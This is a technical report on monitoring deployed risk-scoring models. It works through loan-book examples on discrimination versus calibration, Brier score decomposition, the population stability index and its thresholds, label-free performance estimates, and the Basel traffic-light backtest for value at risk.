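# Monitoring deployed models for loss of calibration and loss of ranking quality

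## Ranking and calibration, and how a model can lose one and keep the other

Many organisations use statistical models to score cases. A bank scores borrowers by how likely they are to default, a hospital scores patients by their risk of a disease, and a company may use a language model to score complaints by urgency. Developers test such a model before release on past cases with known outcomes, but that test goes out of date. When the economy changes, the hospital admits sicker patients, or a supplier changes the software, the scores can go wrong without any error message. Monitoring means comparing the scores with actual outcomes for as long as anyone relies on them.

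Ranking quality, which statisticians call discrimination, is how well a model's scores place cases that turn out positive above cases that do not. A case is positive if the event being predicted occurs, so in lending a default is a positive. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the loans with a stated default risk of 5%, for example, about 5 in 100 should default. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that a model can have either property without the other. A model can also lose either one after deployment while the usual measure of the other hardly changes, so both need monitoring.

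For example, a bank's model sorts 10,000 loans into three grades and assigns each grade a probability of default (PD) within one year. At launch, the PDs are exactly right.

| Grade | Loans | PD | Defaults | Sound loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 5,000 | 2% | 100 | 4,900 |
| Middle | 3,000 | 5% | 150 | 2,850 |
| High risk | 2,000 | 15% | 300 | 1,700 |
| All | 10,000 | 5.5% on average | 550 | 9,450 |

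### Measuring the ranking

The standard measure of ranking is the AUC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Gneiting and Walz (2019), in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, write it as an average over all pairs of one default and one sound loan, where a pair counts 1 if the default has the riskier score, ½ if the scores are equal and 0 otherwise. AUC stands for "area under the curve", meaning the ROC curve, which plots the share of defaults caught against the share of sound loans wrongly flagged at every possible cut-off. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1 and a useless one 0.5. Bankers often quote the Gini coefficient instead, which is 2 × AUC − 1.

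The loan book has 550 × 9,450 = 5,197,500 such pairs. Each of the 300 high-risk defaults outranks the 7,750 sound loans in the other two grades, which gives 2,325,000 correctly ordered pairs. Each of the 150 middle-grade defaults outranks the 4,900 sound loans in the low-risk grade, which adds 735,000. In another 1,427,500 pairs, both loans have the same grade, so each pair counts as half, which adds 713,750. The AUC is therefore (2,325,000 + 735,000 + 713,750) / 5,197,500, or 0.726, and the Gini is 0.452.

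That sum uses loan counts and the order of the grades, but no PDs. Applying a strictly increasing function to every score preserves their order and any ties, so all 5,197,500 comparisons come out as before and the AUC cannot change. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, which estimates the probability of cancer in women with an ovarian tumour. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC the same, but a surgeon who believed the new figures would withhold advanced surgery from women at extremely high risk. MathWorks' *Compare Model Discrimination and Model Calibration to Validate of Probability of Default*, a worked example in a software company's documentation, doubles every PD on about 650,000 records of retail loans. The AUC stays at 0.696 to the last printed digit, while the typical error in the yearly default rate grows from 0.03 to 1.1 percentage points.

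The word "strictly" matters. Suppose the bank gave its low-risk and middle grades a single PD of 3.1%, their joint default rate. That PD would be right on average, but some pairs that had been in order would become ties, and the AUC would drop to 0.683.

### Measuring calibration

The crudest check is overall calibration, which compares the number of events with the sum of the predicted probabilities. The loan model predicts 100 + 150 + 300 = 550 defaults, and 550 occur, so the ratio of observed to predicted is 1. When Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX on 894 women who were not in its development data, the ratio was 1.23, meaning 23% more malignant tumours than predicted. The AUC on the same women was 0.91, which does not reflect the underprediction.

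Predicted and observed totals can also agree because errors cancel, so analysts draw a calibration curve, which shows the observed event rate at each score. A model with three grades gives three points. For a continuous score, the analyst groups neighbouring cases or fits a smooth line. A well-calibrated model's curve lies close to the diagonal, where observed and predicted rates are equal. The curve needs a lot of data. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without. Portfolios of loans to large companies seldom have that many defaults. According to Tasche (2009), in *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves*, a typical portfolio has no more than 1,000 borrowers and may well see fewer than 20 defaults in a year.

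The calibration slope needs less data than a full calibration curve. It measures how steeply the observed log-odds of the event rise with the predicted log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. The ideal slope is 1, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. Bedford, Redfern and colleagues (2024), in *Perioperative risk scores*, describe this on a surgical ward, where 75% of patients with a predicted risk near 100% have the event, as do 25% of those with a predicted risk near 0%. A slope above 1 means the predictions are not extreme enough. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, with a confidence interval that included 1, so its miscalibration was mainly in the overall level of predicted risk. Van Calster and colleagues warned in 2019 that a model with a slope of 1 and the correct total number of predicted events can still have a poor calibration curve, because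 a bend in the middle can leave both unchanged.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 and a non-event as 0, and lower scores are better. The score splits into three parts, a result that *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits to a 1973 paper by Murphy.

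The split takes two steps. Consider one grade with stated probability q and observed rate r. A share r of its loans have squared error (1 − q)², and the rest have q². Their average, r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q², rearranges to (r − q)² + r(1 − r). The first term is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. The second is the variation that remains inside the grade even when the probability is right. Now average over all grades, writing w for each grade's share of the loans and b for the base rate, the share of all loans that default. By the law of total variance, which *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) uses for this step, the variation inside the grades equals the total variation minus the variation between grades. The result is

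Brier score = b(1 − b) − Σ w(r − b)² + Σ w(r − q)²

The three terms are uncertainty, resolution and reliability. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is. Resolution measures how far the grades' default rates differ from the average, and higher is better. Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name. At launch the loan model's score is 0.05198 − 0.00243 + 0 = 0.04955.

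Resolution is similar to ranking quality but not the same. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, place the Brier score and the AUC in separate families. One reason to do so is that the resolution formula squares each difference, which removes its direction. A model that reversed the order of the loan grades would keep its resolution of 0.00243, but its AUC would fall to 1 − 0.726 = 0.274.

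### What fixes the AUC

AUC and calibration look unrelated so far, since rescaling the PDs changes one and leaves the other alone. But the AUC does depend on the calibration curve, through the observed rates. For each grade g, let w_g be its share of the loans and r_g its observed default rate. The w's are the score distribution, the form in which this report meets the case mix, and the r's are the calibration curve. Between them they give the base rate, b = Σ w_g r_g. They also give the make-up of the two groups that the AUC compares:

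- share of all defaults that come from grade g: D_g = w_g r_g / b
- share of all sound loans that come from grade g: N_g = w_g (1 − r_g) / (1 − b)

The AUC is the chance that a random default comes from a riskier grade than a random sound loan, plus half the chance that both come from the same grade:

AUC = Σ D_g × (sum of N over all safer grades + ½ N_g)

The right-hand side contains only w's and r's. The stated PDs only determine the order of the grades. *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* (Tasche, 2006) gives the same step from the score distribution and default curve to the two groups for continuous scores, and Tasche (2009) gives it for grades.

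So if the AUC falls by more than chance would explain, the case mix has changed, the curve has changed, or both have. Three possible changes to the loan book show how differently the checks respond.

**A. Default rates double.** In a recession the grades default at 4%, 10% and 30%. There are 200 + 300 + 600 = 1,100 defaults against 550 predicted. Of the 1,100 × 8,900 = 9,790,000 pairs, 5,940,000 are in the right order and 2,610,000 are ties, so the AUC is 7,245,000 / 9,790,000 = 0.740. The AUC has risen because the defaults are spread over the grades in the same proportions as before, but the high-risk grade now holds 1,400 sound loans, down from 1,700, so fewer sound loans rank badly. Tasche describes a simpler downturn, in which defaulters and non-defaulters each keep their own score distribution and only the proportion between them changes. The AUC then stays the same.

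**B. The rates flatten.** The grades default at 4%, 6% and 8.5%, perhaps because the model's inputs no longer distinguish good borrowers from bad. Defaults total 200 + 180 + 170 = 550, as predicted. Only 2,159,400 pairs are now in the right order, with 1,778,700 ties, and the AUC is 3,048,750 / 5,197,500 = 0.587.

**C. Most loans fall in the middle grade.** The bank's customers change, and 1,000 loans are now low risk, 8,000 middle and 1,000 high risk. Each grade still defaults at its stated rate. The model predicts 20 + 400 + 150 = 570 defaults, and 570 occur. Of the 570 × 9,430 = 5,375,100 pairs, 1,679,000 are in the right order and 3,187,100 are ties. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is 3,272,550 / 5,375,100 = 0.609. Every PD is still correct, but the two loans share a grade in 59% of pairs, up from 27% at launch.

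The expected AUC in the table also helps to tell B from C. It is the AUC the model should have on this case mix if its PDs are right, calculated by replacing the observed rates in the AUC formula with the stated PDs.

| Check | Launch | A: rates double | B: rates flatten | C: grades bunch | Clear signal in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.726 | 0.740 | 0.587 | 0.609 | B, C |
| Expected AUC | 0.726 | 0.726 | 0.726 | 0.609 | C |
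| Observed / predicted defaults | 550 / 550 | 1,100 / 550 | 550 / 550 | 570 / 570 | A |
| Calibration curve | 2, 5, 15% | 4, 10, 30% | 4, 6, 8.5% | 2, 5, 15% | A, B |
| Calibration slope, lowest to highest grade | 1 | 1.08 | 0.37 | 1 | B |
| Brier score | 0.04955 | 0.09365 | 0.05275 | 0.05271 | A |
| – uncertainty | 0.05198 | 0.09790 | 0.05198 | 0.05375 | A |
| – resolution | 0.00243 | 0.00970 | 0.00030 | 0.00104 | A, B, C |
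| – reliability | 0 | 0.00545 | 0.00108 | 0 | A, B |
| Score distribution | – | same | same | changed | C |

A bank would miss the doubling of defaults if it tracked only its AUC, and the flattening if it tracked only the total. The Brier score nearly doubles in A, mostly because defaults have become more common, which raises the uncertainty term whatever the model does. The score differs by only 0.00004 between B and C, although the model has failed in B and is working properly in C. Splitting the score into its components distinguishes the two cases. In B, reliability exceeds resolution, so the forecast is no longer useful by the rule in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, because the bank would get a better Brier score by giving every borrower the average, 5.5%.

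The same confusion arises with continuous scores. In *Model-Based ROC Curve*, Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2021) took a model with a single, normally distributed predictor and an AUC of 0.740. When they halved the spread of the predictor and left its effect alone, the AUC fell to 0.641, though the model was still perfectly calibrated. When they kept the spread and halved the effect, the predictions became too extreme and the AUC also fell to 0.641. Making both changes lowered it to 0.584. Someone who saw only the AUC could not distinguish the first two cases. They propose comparing the whole observed ROC curve with the one implied by the predicted probabilities. If the two curves match and the predicted number of events equals the observed number, then apart from sampling error the model is calibrated at every score.

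The two causes can also act in opposite directions, so the AUC may stay the same while the model gets worse. In *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016) simulated a new population whose patients varied 1.5 times as much on the predictor, while the predictor's effect was a third weaker. The median AUC was 0.92 in both the old population and the new. If the model had still been correct, the wider range of patients should have raised it to 0.96. They found the same pattern in real data, with a model for death within six months of a brain injury. Its AUC was 0.71 in the trial they built it on and 0.72 in another trial, HIT I, but the expected AUC for the HIT I patients was 0.77. In a third trial, SLIN, the AUC fell to 0.68, but the expected value was 0.69, so nearly all of the fall came from a narrower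 range of patients. Judged by a fixed minimum AUC, SLIN would look like the worse result, even though HIT I was the trial in which the model had gone wrong.

### Which decisions need which property

How much either loss matters depends on how people use the scores. Picking the riskiest 5% of loans requires only good ranking. Suppose the bank has staff to review 500 loans and takes them all from the high-risk grade. At launch, it would find 75 future defaults among them, compared with about 27 in a random 500. In the recession, it would find 150, and the wrong PDs would not affect which loans it picked. When default rates flatten across the grades, it would find only about 43.

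When the grades bunch up, the bank still finds 75, despite the much lower AUC, because 1,000 high-risk loans are more than enough to fill the list. If it had reviewed 2,000 loans, the number found would have dropped from 300 to 200. The AUC averages over the entire ranking, but a decision may use only one end of it.

Banks need calibrated PDs to price loans. Tasche calls PDs "crucial determinants" of what banks charge and whom they lend to, and they also determine how much capital a bank sets aside. In the recession, a lender that charges each grade just enough to cover its predicted losses would collect half of what it needs. When default rates become more similar across grades, the lender's total income still covers its total losses, but it charges the safest borrowers for 2 defaults in 100 when they have 4, and the riskiest for 15 when they have 8.5. A competitor with more accurate PDs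 could undercut it on the overcharged borrowers and leave it with the rest.

A model used with a fixed cut-off also needs to be calibrated, at least near the cut-off. Doctors often use a 10% risk of cancer as the point at which ADNEX should lead to advanced surgery. Van Calster and colleagues explain that this means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer treated. If a stated 10% is really 20%, the doctors are making a different trade-off from the one they accepted. The 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues gives an example from heart disease. On 2 million British patients, two models of ten-year risk had almost the same AUC, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. NICE Framingham ranked patients slightly better but overestimated their risk. At the traditional 20% cut-off, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, nearly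 twice the 110 that QRISK2 would have selected.

### Outcomes that arrive late, or never

Most of the checks in the table need labels, the known outcomes of cases. A one-year PD issued today can't be tested for a year, and this wait is called the label delay. Until then, the bank can monitor only the score distribution, which credit scorers usually track with the population stability index (PSI), and the expected AUC, because both depend only on the scores. These measures would change on the first day that the grades bunch up, even though every PD is still right, but they would not change if default rates doubled or flattened, which would make the PDs wrong.

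Partial labels can also mislead. Defaults come in throughout the year, but a bank can confirm that a loan has survived the year only when the year is over. After six months, every settled case is a default, so an analyst who used only settled cases would find a default rate of 100%. The safe approach is to judge only groups of loans whose full year has passed, although the results will always describe the model as it was a year or more ago.

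A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it has outcomes only for those it accepted, who were selected using the model's own scores. Suppose the bank refuses everyone with a PD above 8%, which removes the high-risk grade. The AUC is 0.616 on the 8,000 remaining loans, compared with 0.726 on the full book. The AUC is lower, even though neither the model nor the applicants have changed, because the refusals removed the part of the range where ranking was easiest.

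Selection can also make a loss of ranking quality look like a general rise in risk. If the rates flatten, this bank records 200 + 180 = 380 defaults on its accepted loans where it predicted 250, an excess of 52%. On the full book, the totals agreed and the AUC revealed the problem. With only the accepted loans to go on, the bank might respond by raising all its PDs, including that of the grade it refuses, where the true rate has dropped from 15% to 8.5%. To discover that drop, it would have to lend to some of the people it now turns away, and at the launch rates about 15 of every 100 such loans would default.

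## The population stability index in credit scoring

It takes a year to find out whether a one-year probability of default (PD) was right, so lenders want a check that doesn't need outcomes (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023, *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures*). Most consumer lenders use a scorecard, a logistic regression that adds up points for facts such as income and number of credit cards and turns the total into a PD. Scorecards take so much time and money to develop that a bank may want to keep one for a long time, provided it gets an early sign when the model no longer fits (du Pisanie, Allison and Visagie, 2022, *A Proposed Simulation Technique for Population Stability Testing in Credit Risk Scorecards*).

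Scores are available on the day a customer applies, so lenders compare the people they score now with the people whose records they used to build the model. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) lists the economy, the bank's strategy, its internal policies and regulation as reasons the two groups might differ. A large difference at a US bank can lead to an internal investigation or an audit by the Federal Reserve.

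### The formula and its bands

The usual measure of that difference is the population stability index (PSI). Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace both the name and the thresholds to Lewis's 1994 book *Introduction to Credit Scoring*. The analyst sorts the scores into B bins, which may be the bank's own grades. If q is a bin's share of the reference population and p its share of the current one, then

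PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p / q)

The two factors in each term always have the same sign, so no term is negative and a gain in one bin cannot cancel a loss in another. Multiplying out gives Σ p ln(p/q) + Σ q ln(q/p), which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the current distribution from the reference distribution plus the reverse divergence. Each divergence is the average log-ratio of the two shares, taken over cases from one of the populations. Swapping the populations exchanges the two divergences but leaves their sum unchanged, so the PSI is the symmetric Kullback-Leibler divergence.

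Lewis attached an action to each range of values:

| PSI | Meaning | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | The populations are similar | None |
| 0.10 to 0.25 | There is some change | Investigate |
| Above 0.25 | The change is material | Consider rebuilding the model |

In the loan example, the PSI is largest when most loans move into the middle grade:

| Grade | Share at launch | Share now | Difference | ln(now / launch) | Contribution |
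|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.40 | −1.609 | 0.644 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.80 | +0.50 | 0.981 | 0.490 |
| High risk | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.693 | 0.069 |

The total is about 1.20, nearly five times the level at which Lewis would consider a rebuild, although every PD is still correct. When the default rates double or flatten, the shares stay the same and the PSI is exactly 0.

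The PSI also depends on the choice of bins. If the bank merged its low-risk and middle grades before calculating, the shares would go from 80% and 20% to 90% and 10%, and the PSI would be 0.08, low enough that the same loans would need no action.

Lenders can also calculate the index for each input to the scorecard, and the inputs may shift even when the scores hardly change. In a 2023 review, du Pisanie and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers and increased both the share with no recent credit enquiries, which lowers risk, and the share with a credit card from another provider, which raises it. The PSI was 0.095 for enquiries and 0.205 for cards, but only 0.019 for the grouped probabilities of default (PDs), and the average PD fell from 9.92% to 9.69%.

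A high PSI on an input can also come from the way a bank measures that input. Suppose a scorecard treats more than two recent enquiries as a sign of risk, and a new lender looks up everyone's credit record for a marketing campaign. Everyone gains an enquiry, although nobody has become a worse borrower. du Pisanie and colleagues leave such cases out of their review because the PSI cannot distinguish them from a real change in customers. The difference matters to a bank because the PDs in this example would become too high.

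### What chance does to the index

Two samples from the same population almost never have identical shares, so the PSI is usually above 0 even when nothing has changed. Its average size follows from the formula. For small differences, ln(p/q) is close to (p − q)/q, so each bin contributes about (p − q)²/q. If a bin's true share is s, the difference between its shares in samples of n and m cases has variance s(1 − s)(1/n + 1/m). Dividing by s leaves (1 − s)(1/n + 1/m). The true shares add up to 1, so the sum over all B bins is

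average PSI with no change ≈ (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m)

With ten bins and two samples of 100, that average is 9 × 0.02 = 0.18, well inside the range where Lewis would investigate. With two samples of 100,000, it is 0.00018. The PSI divided by (1/n + 1/m) roughly follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom. By that approximation, the PSI would exceed 0.10 in about 83% of ten-bin comparisons between two samples of 100 from an unchanged population, and 0.25 in about 19%.

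Potgieter and colleagues cite published reports from three South African banking groups that include portfolios of fewer than 100 borrowers. They ran a million simulations for each of several portfolio sizes. They treated the reference shares as exactly known, which roughly halves the noise compared with estimating those shares from a second sample of the same size. The table gives the chance of a PSI of 0.25 or more with ten equal bins.

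| Borrowers | No change | True PSI of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0.0% | 0.03% |

The false alarms at 50 borrowers are a clear fault. Potgieter and colleagues also object to the last row, where a moderate shift hardly ever leads to a rebuild. That objection is weaker, because a true PSI of 0.10 is at the bottom of Lewis's middle band, where his rule calls only for an investigation, and the index gets closer to its true value with more data. Whether a shift of that size is acceptable remains an open question.

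A shift can be quite large before the PSI reaches 0.10. With ten equal bins, it reaches that level when five bins grow from 10% to 13.1% of customers each and the other five shrink to 6.9%, which means about one customer in six has moved. In the loan book, suppose the high-risk grade grows from 20% to 30% of loans and the low-risk grade shrinks from 50% to 40%. Predicted defaults rise from 550 to 680, but the PSI is only 0.063, so Lewis's rule requires no action. If two books of 10,000 loans each differed only by chance, the PSI would average 0.0004.

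In another simulation, du Pisanie and colleagues moved about 5% of customers between the levels of six of the ten inputs. The average PD rose from 9.92% to 10.67%, while the PSI for the PD groups was 0.0055. No input had a PSI above 0.025 except outstanding balance, whose PSI was infinite even though its distribution had not changed. Its bin for the largest balances was empty in the development data and held a few customers in the new data, so the formula divided by zero. When a bin is empty in the new data instead, Potgieter and colleagues leave it out of the sum, but then a grade that loses all its customers adds nothing to the PSI.

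### Significance tests, effect sizes and tolerances

In 2020, Yurdakul and Naranjo proposed replacing the fixed bands with a significance test whose threshold depends on the number of bins and the sample sizes. The threshold is a chi-square value multiplied by (1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the sizes of the two samples. For ten bins and a 1% false-alarm rate, the chi-square value is 21.7, so the threshold is 0.43 for two samples of 100 and 0.00043 for two samples of 100,000.

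A significance test controls false alarms in small portfolios, but in large ones it flags changes that nobody would act on. Du Pisanie and colleagues illustrate this with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. When the share of men among 100,000 customers went from 50% to 50.5%, the test gave a p-value of 0.15%, so a bank relying on it would reject the hypothesis that the population was stable. Some banks recalculate millions of default probabilities each month, and with that much data almost any difference is statistically significant.

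Cancer statistics provide an argument for fixed thresholds on the size of a change. *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index* (Lu, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared US cancer registry data from 2000 and from each year between 2015 and 2020, with more than 240,000 patients a year. Chi-square tests found significant differences in most comparisons, even after a strict correction for the number of tests. Yet Cramér's V, which measures the size of a difference on a scale from 0 to 1, was never above 0.09 in those comparisons.

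Lu and colleagues conclude that the PSI is the better guide, because it was low for neighbouring years and high between 2000 and recent years. But the high values result from an arithmetic error. They put percentages such as 13.55 into the formula instead of proportions such as 0.1355, which makes the PSI 100 times too large. Their highest PSI, 2.96 for patients' ages in 2000 and 2016, should be 0.03. On the usual bands, none of their comparisons shows a change worth investigating. However, the share of patients aged 65 to 69 rose from 13.6% to 16.5%, which could well matter to someone planning cancer care for that age group.

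du Pisanie and colleagues propose two other measures that ignore sample size. The overlap adds up the smaller of the two shares in each bin. It is 0.995 for the change in the share of men, and 0.5 for the loan book when most loans move into the middle grade. A manager can read the second figure directly: half of the distribution has moved. Their other measure divides each bin's change by √(q(1 − q)) and averages the results, weighting each bin by its reference share q. They recommend treating values above 0.1 as important, but in the simulation with six changed inputs that threshold missed several of them, and 0.05 worked better. A fixed effect size avoids trivial alarms, but someone still has to choose the number. The thresholds in use already vary: Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, a help page for statistical software, treats 0.2 as severe, where Lewis used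 0.25.

Potgieter and colleagues try to combine both approaches by testing whether a change exceeds a stated tolerance. The bank chooses δ, the largest change it will accept in any grade's share, and a multiple M of δ. Their Population Resemblance Statistic (PRS) is Σ (p − q)²/q, the same approximation that gave the average PSI above. Two thresholds, which allow for the worst pattern of changes within the tolerance, separate green (keep using the model), amber (monitor it more closely) and red (rebuild it). With the settings the team used on bank data, including M = 2, a portfolio whose shares have moved by δ has a 5% chance of a red result, and one whose shares have moved by 2δ has a 10% chance of a green one. In simulations with 100,000 samples per setting, the error rates came close to these targets, both for 50 borrowers in five grades and for 10,000 in 20 grades.

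They then compared the methods on portfolios from a large South African lender. Four of the 20 comparisons show how much the results can differ:

| Borrowers and grades | PSI | Lewis's bands | Yurdakul and Naranjo's test | PRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in 5 | 0.310 | Red | Green | Amber |
| 500 in 10 | 0.060 | Green | Amber | Red |
| 2,000 in 10 | 0.025 | Green | Red | Red |
| 10,000 in 20 | 0.0045 | Green | Green | Red |

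In the last portfolio, no grade's share moved by more than 0.72 percentage points, and fewer than 3% of borrowers would have to change grade to restore the original shares. That hardly seems to justify rebuilding a model. The result is red because Potgieter and colleagues recommend setting the tolerance, δ, at 0.7 times the smallest standard error of any grade's share. It therefore shrinks with the square root of the number of borrowers, from 4 percentage points for 50 borrowers in five grades to 0.15 points for 10,000 in 20. This brings back much of the oversensitivity that the tolerance was meant to remove.

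A bank could instead base its threshold on how much a shift would change predicted defaults. Potgieter and colleagues show that if no grade's share moves by more than δ, the portfolio's average PD changes by at most δ times the sum of the grades' PDs. For the loan book, that sum is 2% + 5% + 15% = 22%, so a tolerance of one percentage point limits the change in predicted defaults to 22 per 10,000 loans. The bank would need enough data to detect so small a shift, and the bound holds only while the PDs are right. Minitab likewise advises users to consider changing the thresholds according to how well they correspond to model performance.

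### Harmless and damaging drift

The bound on the average PD covers the effect on the portfolio but not on the model. Du Pisanie and colleagues acknowledge that none of the methods they reviewed can show how a change in the inputs affects the model's overall results. In the conference presentation *Drifts, Shifts and Instabilities in Scorecard Model Risk*, Forrest and Djurovic (2025) address this by asking how much the scorecard would change if the bank refitted it to the new data.

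The first example is an invented portfolio of 3,300 borrowers, described by two characteristics that give six possible combinations. In one scenario, about 5,000 more borrowers arrive in the safest combination and default at the same low rate as before. The PSI is 0.75, three times Lewis's upper threshold, yet the refitted scorecard is almost identical, with its largest coefficient going from 2.25 to 2.27. In another scenario, the mix of borrowers hardly changes and the PSI is 0.005, but defaults in one combination jump from 5 out of 100 to 47 out of 142. The same coefficient falls from 2.25 to 0.23, so the old scorecard gives far too much weight to the characteristic it applies to.

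Forrest and Djurovic separate these two kinds of drift with a matrix that converts any small change in the data into the approximate change in the refitted model. For early warning, they restrict the matrix to changes in the mix of borrowers, which a bank can see before any outcomes arrive. They then use singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the directions in which a matrix has the largest effect, to identify the population changes that would move the coefficients most. This gives a weight for each combination of borrower characteristics. The bank multiplies each weight by the change in the number of borrowers with that combination, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold agreed in advance.

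In the paper's example, the weights make an extra borrower in the most sensitive combination count about 120 times as much as one in the least sensitive. The PSI cannot make that distinction, because its formula contains only shares and no information about the model. The method has had little testing so far, since all the examples use small artificial tables and R code still under development. The early-warning version also misses damage from the default rates themselves, which caused most of the damage in the scenario with a PSI of 0.005.

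### Estimating performance without labels

A more direct approach is to estimate the AUC itself before the outcomes arrive, as the expected AUC does for the loan example. With individual PDs instead of grades, the bank compares all pairs of loans as usual, but weights each pair by the chance that the first loan defaults and the second does not:

estimated AUC = Σ p_i(1 − p_j) c_ij / Σ p_i(1 − p_j)

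Here p_i is the stated PD of loan i, and c_ij is the pair's score in the ordinary AUC (1, ½ or 0), with loan i as the default. Both sums run over all pairs of different loans. Other measures can be estimated the same way. The estimated number of defaults in any group is the sum of its PDs, and the estimated Brier score is the average of p(1 − p).

These estimates add something that the PSI lacks, because they translate a change in the mix of loans into its effect on performance. When the high-risk grade grows to 30% of the book, the estimated AUC only slips from 0.726 to 0.722, so the bank need not worry about its ranking. But every estimate assumes that the PDs are still right, as the results for the loan book show:

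| Measure | Launch | Default rates double | Default rates flatten | Most loans in middle grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | – | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Estimated AUC | 0.726 | 0.726 | 0.726 | 0.609 |
| Estimated defaults among 500 high-risk loans | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Actual defaults among them | 75 | 150 | About 43 | 75 |
| Estimated Brier score | 0.04955 | 0.04955 | 0.04955 | 0.05271 |
| Actual Brier score | 0.04955 | 0.09365 | 0.05275 | 0.05271 |

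The scores are identical at launch, after the default rates double and after they flatten, so any formula that uses only the scores, however sophisticated, gives the same result all three times. Including the model's inputs in the calculation does not solve the problem, because people's circumstances can change in ways the inputs don't capture. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which customers will repay their arrears. Inflation or higher interest rates may leave those customers less able to pay while the model's inputs still look stable.

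Miscalibration can even raise the estimated AUC. Suppose someone changes the three PDs from 2%, 5% and 15% to 1%, 5% and 30%, while the loans and their true default rates remain as they were at launch. The order of the grades is the same, so the real AUC is still 0.726. The estimated AUC rises to 0.840 because, under the formula, a wider gap between the PDs implies that the model separates good borrowers from bad ones more sharply.

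## The Basel traffic light for banks' trading-risk models

A bank that trades shares, bonds and currencies can work out its gain or loss every evening, while a lender has to wait for defaults. Regulators use these daily results to test banks' forecasts of trading losses. The usual forecast is value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small, specified share of days. If a bank's one-day value at risk at the 99% level is $10 million, it expects to lose more than that on one trading day in 100.

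The test comes from *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996), published by the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation. The Committee was about to let banks use their own models to calculate the capital they must hold against trading losses. A bank that forecast smaller losses would need less capital, so the Committee wanted to penalize forecasts that were too low. Every quarter, the bank counts its exceptions, the days in the past 12 months (about 250 trading days) on which it lost more than the forecast.

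### Green, yellow and red

If the model is right, each day has a 1% chance of an exception. If the days are also independent of each other, the number of exceptions follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of exactly k of them is

C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to pick k days out of 250. The average is 2.5 exceptions. The chance of four or fewer is 89.2%, and the chance of five or fewer is 95.9%. The yellow zone begins at the first count where this running total reaches 95%, which is 5. The red zone begins where it reaches 99.99%, which is 10.

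Since a count of 5 is already yellow, a correct model leaves the green zone 10.8% of the time, about twice as often as the 95% might suggest. It lands in red about once in 4,000 tests. Repeating the sum with higher exception rates shows what happens to models that forecast losses too low:

| True share of days with an exception | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
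| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model with twice the intended number of exceptions therefore stays green 44% of the time. Starting the yellow zone at 4 exceptions would reduce that to 26%, but it would also flag 24% of correct models. Starting it at 7 would flag only 1.4% of correct models but miss 76% of models with twice the intended number. No single cut-off keeps both errors low, so the Basel Committee chose three zones, with the middle one for results that could come from either kind of model. Its current *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* keeps the probabilities and boundaries but calls the middle zone amber.

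### The price of an exception

A bank's capital requirement is its modelled risk times a multiplier, and exceptions raise the multiplier. The base multiplier was 3 in 1996 and is 1.5 in the current Basel text, *Internal models approach*, in force since 2023.

| Exceptions | Add-on to 3 (1996) | Add-on to 1.5 (current) | Increase over the base, both texts | Increase needed if results are normally distributed |
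|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 17% | 18% |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 22% | 22% |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 25% | 26% |
| 9 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 28% | 29% |
| 10 or more | 1.00 | 0.50 | 33% | 33% at ten |

The add-ons and the base have both halved, so the proportional penalty is the same. The last column follows the Committee's reasoning about the size of the add-ons. Five exceptions in 250 days mean that the forecast covered 98% of days instead of 99%. In a normal distribution, the 98% point is 2.05 standard deviations from the mean and the 99% point is 2.33, so the forecast would have to be 13% larger to cover 99%. The Committee writes that it also took account of fat tails, where extreme losses are more common than in a normal distribution. Fat tails would call for larger increases, but the add-ons are almost exactly what the normal distribution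 requires.

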